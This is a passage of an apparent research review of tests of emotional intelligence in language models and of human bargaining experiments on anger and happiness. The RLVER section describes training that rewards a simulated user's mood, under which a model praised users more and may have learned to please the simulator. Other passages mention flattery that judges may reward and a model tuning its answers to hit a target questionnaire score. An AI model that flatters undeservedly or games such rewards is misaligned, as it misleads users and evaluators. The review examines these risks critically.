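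Some of the difficulty in English may come from the wording, because Lv and colleagues selected the 62 emotions for their relevance to Chinese expression, and distinctions that are clear in Chinese may be less clear in English. In Chinese, GPT-5 scored 57.6% on hidden emotions, not far below its 66.9% on open ones. Whatever the cause, the weakness matters for bargaining, where people often have reasons to hide what they feel. For example, a seller who writes "sure, if that's what you think it's worth" may be about to walk away.

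### What an average rating can hide

FACET and EQ-Bench 3 both report ratings in the style of Elo, the system that ranks chess players. Under the Elo formula, a model with rating R beats an opponent with rating S with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. GPT-5's average rating for its English replies was 949.2 and Kimi-k2's was 1262.9. The gap is 313.7 points, so the formula gives GPT-5 a 1 in 7.08 chance, or about 14%. Yet Lv and colleagues report that GPT-5 won only 1.43% of its English comparisons with Kimi-k2, leaving out draws. They give its results against three opponents in each language, and the formula does badly on several of them:

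| GPT-5's opponent | Win rate the ratings imply | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-k2, English | 14.1% | 1.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, English | 32.1% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 22.5% | 24.9% |
| Kimi-k2, Chinese | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 21.1% | 33.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, Chinese | 7.9% | 34.7% |

One reason is that Lv and colleagues didn't use true Elo ratings but TrueSkill, a related system that represents each model's skill as a bell curve. They adjusted it so that a decisive win moves the ratings more than a narrow one. A model that loses often but narrowly can therefore end up with a higher rating than its win rate would justify.

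A single scale also implies that a model will do worse against higher-rated opponents. In Chinese, GPT-5 won 35% of its comparisons with Doubao, the highest-rated model, but only 12% with Kimi-k2, which was second. Elo ratings that rank Doubao first can't produce this pattern, because they imply that GPT-5 would win least often against Doubao.

Averaging over tasks hides even more, because GPT-5 ranked second of nine in English at helping users cope but last at both matching their mood and sounding natural. The formula gives it a 32% chance against Kimi-k2 on coping and 1.4% on naturalness. Someone who wants a model to help a frightened family plan for a risky operation would care much more about coping than naturalness. The published average is also not a simple mean, which would be 930 for GPT-5's five English ratings.

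### Simulated users whose mood changes

In FACET and in most EQ-Bench 3 scenarios, the user's messages don't depend on what the model says. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test from the Chinese technology company Tencent, instead uses a second model to play the user and track the user's mood.

1. A model invents a person with a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. It also sets rules for how the person will react to different kinds of reply.
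2. The model under test replies to the person's opening message.
3. The simulating model reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, and raises or lowers a mood score.
4. It writes the person's next message in keeping with the new mood, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. The mood at the end, on a scale of 0 to 100, is the tested model's score.

A simulated user might complain that her brother never helps look after their mother, while secretly wanting to hear that her anger is fair. If the model proposed a care schedule, her mood score might fall from 50 to 40, and her next message would be curt. If the model then acknowledged how unfair the arrangement is, her score might rise to 60.

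Zhang and colleagues tested 18 models on 100 such conversations. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o did best, with an average final mood of 79.9, and it brought 51 of the 100 simulated users to the top of the scale. The August 2024 version scored 31.8. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, came last with 19.1, and 70 of its conversations ended with the user's mood below 10. The same models differ far less in popularity on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes.

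Zhang and colleagues report two correlations that are weaker evidence that simulated moods resemble real ones than they first appear, because both mainly show that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself. The first is a correlation of 0.82 between the final mood and scores on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that counselors use to assess how well a client feels understood. DeepSeek-V3 played the users, generated their private thoughts, and then completed the questionnaire based on those thoughts. The second correlation, of 0.79 with the quality of the dialogue, also relied on DeepSeek-V3's ratings.

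In a small but more informative check, four people read 100 points in the conversations, with the same background information as the simulator, and judged whether the user's mood should go up or down. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average and with one another 78.5% of the time. So the simulator usually gets the direction right, at least as outsiders judge it. The annotators didn't estimate how far the mood should move, although the final score depends on that. When GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 played the users instead, the ranking of ten models correlated at 0.84 or more with the original ranking, so changing the simulator made only a moderate difference.

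### Training a model to raise the mood

Once a program produces a mood score automatically, developers can use it to train a model. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on conversations with simulated users in 500 supportive scenarios. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and a program adjusts it toward those that earn a higher reward. The reward was the simulated user's final mood score divided by 100.

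After training that required the model to write out its thinking before each reply, its score on the Tencent test rose from 13.3 to 79.2, level with the best version of GPT-4o. The share of conversations that ended with the mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Without the written thinking, the same training method reached a score of 61.7. The model's score on a mathematics test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6, but that test doesn't measure whether the trained model would still correct an upset user's mistake.

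DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what pleases DeepSeek-V3. Two of Wang and colleagues' other results suggest that it did. In casual conversation, which it wasn't trained on, the model improved less, from 37.8 to 62.1, and 30% of the conversations still ended badly. When the simulated users were more reserved and harder to satisfy, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. Both scores are still much higher than the original model's, so it learned something beyond the quirks of one kind of user. No humans took part, so we don't know whether any of the gain would carry over to conversations with people.

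Wang and colleagues also tracked how the model raised users' moods. It began to praise users much more often and made more attempts to identify their unspoken concerns, but it still rarely gave advice. The change wasn't simply due to longer replies. The researchers describe it as a move toward genuine empathy, but rewarding a model for making people feel good would naturally have the same result, whether or not the praise was deserved. The reward doesn't depend on price, so it wouldn't teach a model to bargain.

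### How people rate empathy from AI

People also tend to rate AI replies highly. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts seeking support. People with a background in psychology wrote one set, and three language models wrote the others. Independent raters gave the human replies an average empathy score of 3.71, compared with 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo, 4.14 for Llama 3.1 and 4.20 for Qwen2.5. These differences are moderate, around 0.4 standard deviations. The models' replies also tended to follow a template, which is easy to miss in one reply but would become obvious over many conversations.

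People's ratings of a reply depend partly on who they think wrote it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that a person had. Replies labelled as human got higher ratings for empathy and support, which differences in wording can't explain. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings.

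Labelling a reply as AI-written doesn't necessarily remove its advantage. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that people rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders even when they knew which were which. The two results are compatible, because a labelled AI reply can lose some of its appeal and still be rated above a weaker human reply. Ovsyannikova's raters were also reading replies to somebody else, whereas Rubin's participants had described their own experiences. Learning that a machine wrote the message may matter more to the person it is meant to comfort, and tests with anonymous transcripts can't detect this effect.

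### Whether judges reward length, style or flattery

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence against a common objection to all these tests, that a model judge can't recognize emotional intelligence and rewards superficial features instead. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three models rated 200 supportive conversations on 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. The median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. The crowdworkers were less reliable.

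The results don't show that Gemini was a better rater than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is a steadier target than any one expert. Agreement was highest on behavior visible in the text. Experts agreed with one another at 0.69 on whether a supporter gave unsolicited advice, but only at 0.43 on whether the supporter demonstrated understanding. People wrote all the supportive messages, so the study doesn't establish that model judges are equally reliable on polished replies from other models.

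Model judges agree less with people in some of the settings where developers use them. In *EmplifAI* (2026), which covers Japanese medical conversations, a Gemini judge gave near-perfect scores to a GPT model's dialogues, which people rated at 4.03 out of 5 for empathy and 3.87 for the sense of security they gave. The judge's scores did correlate with people's for most of the other models, so it could tell better dialogues from worse ones even if it scored them too generously. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that people were more likely to pick the same conversation as the judge when the judge's scores were further apart, which suggests that large gaps on a leaderboard are more reliable than small ones.

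*RP-Bench*, a community project on role-play, found no agreement between model judges and human voters. It compared several kinds of model judging with 2,013 votes from 338 people, and the correlations between their rankings of 20 models ranged from −0.31 to −0.07. The voters were hobbyists who favored engaging stories, while the frontier models they ranked low did best at following rules, so the voters and the judges may have been scoring different qualities. The project also found that judging each pair only once is unreliable, because a judge's choice can depend on which reply comes first. Lv and colleagues avoided this by having their judge read every pair in both orders.

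Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the FACET replies and was also one of the nine models in the contest, so it might have favored its own replies. Lv and colleagues had checked seven candidate judges against three experts on 75 questions. GPT-5 agreed with the experts slightly more often overall, at 0.67 compared with Gemini's 0.64, but the team chose Gemini because it was the best at judging naturalness, at 0.57 compared with GPT-5's 0.43. The replies were anonymous, and Gemini ranked its own seventh in English and third in Chinese. These rankings don't suggest blatant favoritism, although a different judge might have ranked Gemini's replies even lower.

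Length bias is the easiest to correct, and both tests try to correct it. EQ-Bench 3 shortens long transcripts before comparing them, and FACET applies a length penalty. A judge that matches human preferences could still have this bias, because people have it too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* reports that people choosing between chatbot answers strongly preferred certain lengths and formats, and its leaderboard adjusts for these preferences statistically.

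Flattery is harder to correct for. Models can recognize it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model's ratings of flattery and agreement in 160 conversations matched people's ratings at least as well as people's ratings matched one another. But a judge that can spot flattery when asked about it may still give a flattering reply a high mark for empathy, and human raters could make the same mistake. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that ratings of empathy and helpfulness don't directly measure whether a reply endorses what the user has said. A direct test would be to add an undeserved compliment to some replies, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and check whether the scores go up.

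Experts and crowdworkers stand in for the person in the conversation, whereas *AttuneBench* collected judgments from that person. Eleven participants had 200 conversations with language models and, at each turn, ranked three replies: the original, an alternative that took account of their stated preferences, and one they had written themselves. Eleven other models then tried to predict the rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, putting 64.6% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced rankings that ran slightly against the participants' own. Part of the difficulty may be that participants liked their own drafts for reasons nobody else could see. Still, a model judge has to do something close to predicting which reply a particular person will prefer, and most of these models did that barely better than chance, or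 worse.

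## Whether the scores measure emotional intelligence

A high score on an emotional intelligence test could reflect insight into emotions, but it could also reflect skilled reading, memory of the questions, or a good guess at the answers the test's writers wanted. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Psychologists cannot observe emotional intelligence directly, so they look for signs that a test is valid. Scores should stay the same after irrelevant changes, such as reordering the answer options. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies these ideas to language models, scores should correlate with those from tests of similar qualities, and only with those. They should also predict what the test-taker does outside the test.

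Much of the evidence about language models comes from questionnaires on personality and attitudes, which have no right answers, so it applies to emotional intelligence tests only by analogy.

### Rewording, reordering and translation

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values. In one item, respondents rate how much they agree that women seek power by getting control over men. The researchers then reworded the items, reversed the answer scale, or changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt, and counted how many answers stayed the same.

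Rewording the questions made little difference, and most models were about as consistent as 150 people who answered both versions. Changing the punctuation also had little effect. But most models gave noticeably different answers when the scale ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" rather than the reverse. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. Both are small models, so these are extreme cases.

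Tests with right answers can be fragile too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model had to work out a character's false belief about an object's location. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was on a box instead of in it. EmoBench's question about Susan's mother, who hugs her without knowing about the job offer, calls for the same kind of reasoning. Newer models may not make this mistake, but a high score on one wording doesn't rule it out.

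Paech reports that EQ-Bench scores varied by only 2.93% between runs. That is good repeatability, but each run used the same 60 questions, so we don't know how much the scores would change if the questions were worded differently.

Translation causes larger shifts. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 21 questionnaires in eight languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in another language differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2%. People who speak several languages usually get similar results in each. GPT-5's score on FACET's hidden emotions differed even more, by 26 points between Chinese and English.

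### The correlation with general knowledge

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should correlate more with one another than with tests of other abilities. Across the models that Paech tested, EQ-Bench scores instead correlated at 0.97 with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but agreed only weakly with SECEU, an earlier test of emotional understanding. SECEU's crowd-based answer key may partly explain the weak agreement.

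The correlation between these models' MMLU and EQ-Bench scores is 0.97, and squaring it gives the share of variance the two sets of scores have in common, about 94%. That leaves at most 6% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores for anything specific to emotions, and some of that is random error. Paech suggests that the two tests may capture similar aspects of broad intelligence.

One reply is that some overlap is to be expected, because emotional intelligence correlates with general intelligence in people too. Understanding that Dana is offended by a joke about her father's bicycle takes reasoning as well as sensitivity. But Paech calls the link in humans contentious, and nobody claims a correlation close to 0.97. If it were 0.3, for instance, the two abilities would share only 9% of their variance.

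A better reply is that the range of models inflates the figure. Among children aged 3 to 15, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability, because older children have both bigger feet and more schooling. Paech's models likewise ranged from small chat models to GPT-4, and the stronger ones tended to be better at everything. If r is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread of MMLU scores in a narrower group, as a fraction of the full spread, the expected correlation in the narrower group is

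ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For models with a quarter of the original spread, this gives 0.2425 / 0.343, or about 0.71, so the two tests would share only about half their variance. The formula assumes that scores scatter equally around the trend for weak and strong models, so 0.71 is only a rough estimate.

Given the 0.97 correlation between EQ-Bench and MMLU scores, general ability is enough to explain why a strong model outscores a weak one on EQ-Bench. The correlation doesn't prove that EQ-Bench tests only general knowledge. To find out whether it tests anything else, researchers would need to compare models with similar MMLU scores and check whether those with higher EQ-Bench scores also do better on other tests of emotional understanding.

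### Whether the parts group together

If the branches of emotional intelligence are distinct skills, a test-taker who does well on one task in a branch should tend to do well on the others in that branch. Factor analysis is a way to find groups of tasks whose scores rise and fall together. Its basic model is x = Lf + e, where x is the set of scores, f is a smaller set of hidden abilities or traits called factors, L records how strongly each score depends on each factor, and e is error.

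*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) used this method to compare 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The people and the models answered a 60-item questionnaire on six dimensions of personality and a 42-item one on dark traits such as sadism. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark traits, the other two models' answers showed no sign of any underlying factor. On the personality questionnaire, the expected structure fitted people's answers only moderately well, but for GPT-3.5 it produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 the calculation never reached a solution. When the researchers instead grouped items by patterns in the answers, the groups from people's answers were mostly sensible. Lin describes the models'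 groups as arbitrary and dependent mainly on whether agreeing with an item raised or lowered the score.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that these traits may not exist in language models at all. But their method treats repeated runs of one model as if they were different people. A model's answers vary between runs because of random sampling, and we wouldn't expect that randomness to reproduce the structure of personality differences between people, even if the model had stable tendencies.

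Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, got more favorable results with a method that creates more variation. They used a 13-item survey on whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful, whether they are easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. Each of 500 runs per model began with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the remaining questions one at a time, with all the earlier answers in view. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, answers on the same topic correlated and the three topics stayed distinct, as they did for 248 people. The topics were also distinct in Llama 2's answers, but its answers on buying again correlated only weakly with one another.

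Usefulness and ease of use also predicted the intention to buy. The first two rows of the table give the strength of each link.

| | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness → intention to buy | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Ease of use → intention to buy | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Variation in intention explained | 59.9% | 44.3% | 37.3% | 18.4% | 19.7% |

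This is evidence that models know which human attitudes go together, and the newer model in each family did better. That knowledge is part of understanding people, so it is some evidence of ability. However, ease of use mattered most to people, while usefulness mattered most to every model. Li and colleagues count the models as matching people because all the links are positive and statistically significant, which is a lenient standard. The answers were also tested only as predictors of other answers in the same survey, not of actual purchases.

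Neither study tested emotional intelligence, but the published FACET scores allow a rough check across different models. Lv and colleagues class the recognition of open and hidden emotions as perception, and emotion prediction, crisis recognition and social adequacy (choosing the best response to a social dilemma) as cognition. The scores don't divide that way. Across the nine models, the English scores for the first four of these tasks correlate with one another at 0.75 to 0.87, but with social adequacy at only 0.01 to 0.15. The Chinese scores show a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.94 among the four tasks and −0.33 to 0.12 with social adequacy.

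One possible reason is that recognizing what someone feels and choosing how to respond are separate skills. That would matter for bargaining, which needs both. But the comparison covers only nine models, and their English scores for social adequacy all lie between 57% and 69%, so chance could easily hide a real correlation. The ranking of models on AttuneBench also changes with the measure, and no model is best overall. A single score for a model's emotional intelligence probably hides differences that matter in use.

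Lin argues that before comparing models with people, researchers must establish measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same ability would get the same score. If so, the items that are hard for people should also be hard for models. In the study by Schlegel and colleagues, item difficulty for people and for models correlated at 0.46, so the two shared only about 21% of their variance. The models' higher average shows that they chose the keyed answer more often, but not that they have more of the same ability.

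### Memorized questions

Models learn from text that includes many published tests. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs of this in 21 models, using four well-known questionnaires on personality, values, morality and dark traits. When they removed the most important word from an item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79% of the time. The models also identified the trait behind each item with an average score of 0.94 out of 1.

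Identifying the trait is weak evidence of memorization, since anyone who understands the word "reserved" can guess that the item is about extraversion. Filling in the missing words is better evidence, although a good reader could guess some of those too. Han and colleagues also asked models to aim for a particular score. GPT-5 missed the target by only 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. A model that can do this could present whatever personality seems to suit the situation.

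Han and colleagues didn't include an emotional intelligence test. Memorization would be a more direct problem on a test with right answers, because a model that had seen the answer key could score well without understanding anything. Peereboom and colleagues' results are weak evidence that exposure to a test during training affects the answers. Of their two questionnaires, the one on dark traits came out in December 2021, after the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, and it was the one on which the models' answers had no structure at all. But the questionnaires also differ in subject, so the date may have nothing to do with it.

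A fairly easy way to check for memorization would be to compare models' scores on published items and on new ones that people find equally hard. ChatGPT-4's version of the short STEU could supply the new items, because people found it about as hard as the original. A model that did much better on the original would probably have memorized it. Equal scores would make memorization a less likely explanation, although language models may do better on items and an answer key that another language model wrote.

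### Answer keys from one culture

Even a model that has never seen a test may do well on it by learning the opinions of the people who wrote the answer key. A question from FACET shows how much the scoring can depend on those opinions. The test-taker is the best man at a friend's wedding and saw the groom being promiscuous at the bachelor party, but doesn't know what the couple have agreed about such things. The day before the wedding, the bride, also a close friend, asks whether he noticed anything unusual. The options include telling her the truth, denying everything, and suggesting that she talk to the groom. The option scored as correct is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her serious doubts persist.

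Lv and colleagues reason that this protects the bride's long-term interests without accusing anyone. Many people would disagree, since it could halt a wedding while concealing the reason. Someone who values honesty between friends might tell her, and someone who thinks outsiders should keep out of a marriage might tell her to talk to the groom. A model that chose either answer would lose a point for having different values, even if it understood everyone's feelings.

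Majority scoring, as on the MSCEIT, has the same problem, because the majority depends on who is in the sample. A reply that one culture considers tactful may seem evasive in another. Lv and colleagues suggest that social adequacy rests on globally recognized norms, because models' scores on it barely correlated (−0.10) with their overall advantage in one language or the other. But this result only describes models, and researchers would have to survey people in different countries to find out whether they agree with the key.

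AttuneBench avoids the problem by scoring models against participants' own reports, as Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* describes. This method suits a test of whether a model understands a particular person, but people can misjudge their own feelings, and a small group of participants can't represent every culture.

### Scores and behavior

For anyone who plans to use a model, what matters most is whether its score predicts what it does. Jung and colleagues tested this by pairing each of their questionnaires with a realistic task:

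- For sexism, models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words.
- For racism, models recommended neighborhoods to white and Black users whose profiles were otherwise identical, and the researchers compared how well-off the neighborhoods were.
- For morality, models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

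The questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But questionnaire scores had weak or negative links to behavior. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of language that can hurt women applying for senior jobs. Larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but make more biased recommendations. So two tests can agree even if neither predicts behavior.

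Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Emotional intelligence tests should be less affected by this, because safety training doesn't discourage a model from answering that Alfonso feels relieved. But the tests can still be a poor guide to behavior. On FACET, GPT-5 answered accurately, but its replies were rated poorly.

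### Whether scores predict deals or persuasion

No published study appears to have correlated models' emotional intelligence scores with their results in negotiation or persuasion. Researchers have studied the link with negotiation in people, and *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of how personality, cognitive ability and emotional intelligence predict negotiation outcomes.

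The closest evidence on bargaining comes from *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), in which models with higher scores on tests of general ability such as MMLU generally got better prices and won more often in a buying and selling game, though with exceptions. This makes a correlation between emotional intelligence scores and bargaining results hard to interpret. If MMLU scores correlated at 0.8 with profits, then EQ-Bench scores, which correlate at 0.97 with MMLU scores, would correlate with profits at about 0.97 × 0.8, or 0.78, even if emotional understanding contributed nothing beyond general ability.

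*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether successful persuasion depends on working out what the other person knows and wants. A persuader tries to get a target to choose policy A from three options. The target starts out preferring C and lacks four of the nine relevant facts. If it learned all four, it would choose B. It chooses A only after learning two particular facts, so the persuader has to reveal those and withhold the others.

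The first targets were programs that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did very well when it was shown what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. When the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, whether the targets played an assigned role or expressed their own views. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade through rhetoric without planning around the other person's state of mind. If that extends to emotions, a model with a low emotional intelligence score could still be very persuasive. However, o3's advantage was statistically significant only when it was shown information about the target's views, so that information may have helped.

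*PerSo* (2026) tests emotion and persuasion together. Models predict the beliefs, emotions and intentions in a person's next reply, then pick out the message that changed the person's mind. But recognizing a persuasive message is a different skill from writing one. Persuasion may also involve several skills. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had models try to extract money from one another, and found a correlation of only 0.33 between skill at persuading and skill at resisting persuasion.

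To fill the gap, a study would give a range of models both keyed and judged tests of emotional intelligence, with new questions, and then have them negotiate and persuade without any instruction about emotion. The negotiations could use scenarios like those in the *PieArena* benchmark (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which come from business school courses and have results from trained students for comparison. The counterparts should be people, because simulated ones can mislead. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), models playing more agreeable negotiators got lower scores in disputes, but no personality trait predicted the scores of real people.

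The researchers would count failed talks and measure attitude and compliance separately, then check whether emotional intelligence predicted any of these outcomes among models of similar general ability. After adjusting for general ability, they would need about 30 models to detect a correlation of 0.5 and more than 80 to detect one of 0.3.

Finding that many distinct models may be hard, and a correlation wouldn't prove that emotional intelligence caused the better results. A smaller experiment could test the cause directly by comparing one model before and after training that raises its emotional intelligence score. The RLVER project already has such a pair, since its training made Qwen2.5-7B much better at raising simulated users' moods and barely changed its mathematics score. If both versions sold the same bicycles to randomly assigned buyers, the difference in their profits would show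 how the training affected negotiation. A further comparison would be needed to separate the effect of understanding buyers better from that of the trained model's habit of praising them.

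## Bargaining experiments with human participants

In many psychology experiments on emotion in bargaining, all participants receive the same offers and only the accompanying emotion varies, so a reliable difference in what they concede must come from the emotion. Expressing anger wins concessions in some experiments but loses the angry negotiator money in others. A theory by the psychologist Gerben van Kleef explains much of this variation.

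### Reactions and inferences

In Van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information (EASI), set out in *How Emotions Regulate Social Life* (2009), one person's emotion affects another's behavior by causing an emotional reaction and by conveying information. Suppose a buyer angrily rejects the price of a bicycle. The seller may take offense and feel less inclined to help, but may also infer that the buyer won't pay much more, and lower the price to save the sale. If the buyer is cheerful instead, the seller may enjoy the exchange more but infer that the buyer can afford a higher price.

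In *Exploring the Social Nature of Emotion*, van Kleef writes that inferences predict behavior better when people think carefully, and reactions predict it better when they don't, perhaps because they are short of time. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2010) add that reactions matter more in cooperative settings and inferences in competitive ones. Haggling over a price is competitive, so anger should often work there.

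A simple calculation shows when it should fail. The seller won't go below $800, has asked for $1,000, and could drop to $950, which the buyer would certainly accept. Let p be the seller's estimate of the chance that the buyer would pay $1,000. Let b be the seller's gain from selling to somebody else if the buyer leaves, and c the dollar value of the seller's distaste for dealing with this buyer. Dropping the price is worth 150 − c, and holding firm is worth p(200 − c) + (1 − p)b. The seller should therefore drop the price if

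b + c < (150 − 200p) / (1 − p).

With a calm buyer, p might be 0.9, which makes the right-hand side −300, so the seller holds firm. If an angry message lowers p to 0.6, the right-hand side rises to 75, and a seller who has no other buyer and does not feel insulted concedes. But if a second buyer would pay $900, b is 100 and the seller holds firm. The seller also holds firm if the message includes an insult they would pay $80 to avoid. If the seller thinks the anger is faked, p stays at 0.9 and the seller holds firm.

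### Anger and happiness with scripted offers

Van Kleef's thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), describes the best-known experiments, which he conducted with Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead. In the first, 128 students in Amsterdam tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones, negotiating the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. The best possible deal earned them 760 points. Points improved their chances in a lottery, which they could enter only if they reached an agreement.

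The buyer was a computer program that made everyone the same six offers, but the students thought it was another student. After the first, third and fifth rounds, they read what they believed was a private note about the buyer's intentions. One version of the note began "this offer makes me really angry", another began "I am happy with this offer", and the control version gave only the buyer's next offer.

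Between the first and last rounds, students conceded 210 points to the angry buyer, 173 to the control buyer, who stated no emotion, and 122 to the happy buyer. The angry buyer therefore gained 37 points more than the control, about 5% of the maximum, while the happy buyer gained 51 fewer. Based on the test statistics, the buyer's emotion accounted for about 9% of the variation in students' average demands.

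The angry buyer also made students angrier and left a much worse impression than the happy buyer (1.68 versus 3.55 on a five-point scale). Students still conceded more to the buyer they liked least, so what they inferred from the buyer's anger must have influenced them more than their own anger and dislike.

If students were using anger to infer the buyer's limits, they should have paid less attention to it when the buyer was already conceding. Van Kleef tested this with another 103 students by varying how quickly the buyer conceded. This experiment had no neutral condition, so it compared anger only with happiness.

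| Buyer's concessions | Points conceded to an angry buyer | Points conceded to a happy buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 240 | 73 |
| Moderate | 219 | 146 |
| Large | 208 | 166 |

The gap shrank as predicted, and was not statistically significant when the buyer made large concessions. Students who faced a stubborn buyer also thought its minimum terms were tougher when it was angry (8.98 on a 15-level scale) than when it was happy (7.17). Adjusting for these estimates weakened the link between the buyer's emotion and students' concessions by about 40%, from a standardized regression coefficient of 0.57 to 0.34. That fits the theory, though some students may have conceded first and then justified it by deciding the buyer was tough.

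These experiments measured how much participants conceded, not whether they reached a deal. Van Kleef stopped the negotiation after six rounds and excluded the few students who had agreed earlier, because in his experience they did not take the task seriously. The students had no other buyer, and the angry buyer never walked out. The design therefore leaves out the main risk of anger, which is that the negotiation fails. In Luca and colleagues' simulations, almost all of the angry buyers' negotiations failed.

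### When anger backfires

Several later experiments tested when anger should fail. Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, varied the recipient's alternatives to a deal. In one experiment, people read about a negotiator who was or wasn't angry. In the other, pairs bargained face to face after one of them was advised to show anger or no emotion. Recipients saw the angry negotiator as tougher, but in both experiments anger won larger concessions only from people with poor alternatives. The anger in the face-to-face experiment came from a live opponent, so the effect doesn't depend on scripted notes.

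Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) found that anger about an offer won concessions but anger at the person who made it did not. A seller can infer something about the buyer's limit from "that price is ridiculous" but not from an insult like "you're ridiculous".

People also differ in whether they consider anger acceptable. ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which Asian and Asian American participants made smaller concessions to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. They conceded more to an angry opponent when the experimenters told them that anger was acceptable in the study. European Americans became less likely to concede when told that anger was unacceptable. A model instructed to sound angry with every customer would therefore get different results from different customers.

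Anger can backfire as a negotiating tactic when it is insincere. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) compared surface acting, in which people display an emotion they don't feel, with deep acting, in which they work themselves into feeling it. Surface-acted anger reduced trust, which led the other side to make higher demands than they did in response to no emotion. Deep-acted anger led to lower demands. A customer who receives an angry message from a chatbot has much less reason to believe the anger than van Kleef's students did, since they thought they were secretly reading the buyer's notes.

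Even sincere anger may do a negotiator more harm than good when the other side can do more than adjust an offer. In *Tactical anger in negotiation* (2022), pairs of people negotiated freely and could both gain by trading across issues. Anger generally reduced trust and made the two sides worse at carrying out their agreement, so angry negotiators ended up claiming less value. For instance, someone who gets $50 off a bicycle by shouting at the dealer may find the dealer slow to do the free repairs that were part of the deal. An experiment that stops at the last offer would miss this loss.

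The other side can also walk away, and the angry negotiator then loses the whole gain. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) argue that earlier research overlooked this response, although people had reported less desire to deal with angry negotiators again.

### Positive emotion and warm wording

Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson (2006), in *The three faces of Eve*, got results that look like the opposite of van Kleef's. They ran three experiments on deliberate displays of positive, negative or neutral emotion:

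- In an hour-long dispute, pairs were more likely to agree on a future business relationship if one of them had received coaching to show positive emotion.
- People watched a video in which an actor made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They were more likely to accept it from a pleasant negotiator than from an unpleasant one.
- When people could reply to a video with a counteroffer, they made more extreme demands of a negative negotiator than of a positive or neutral one.

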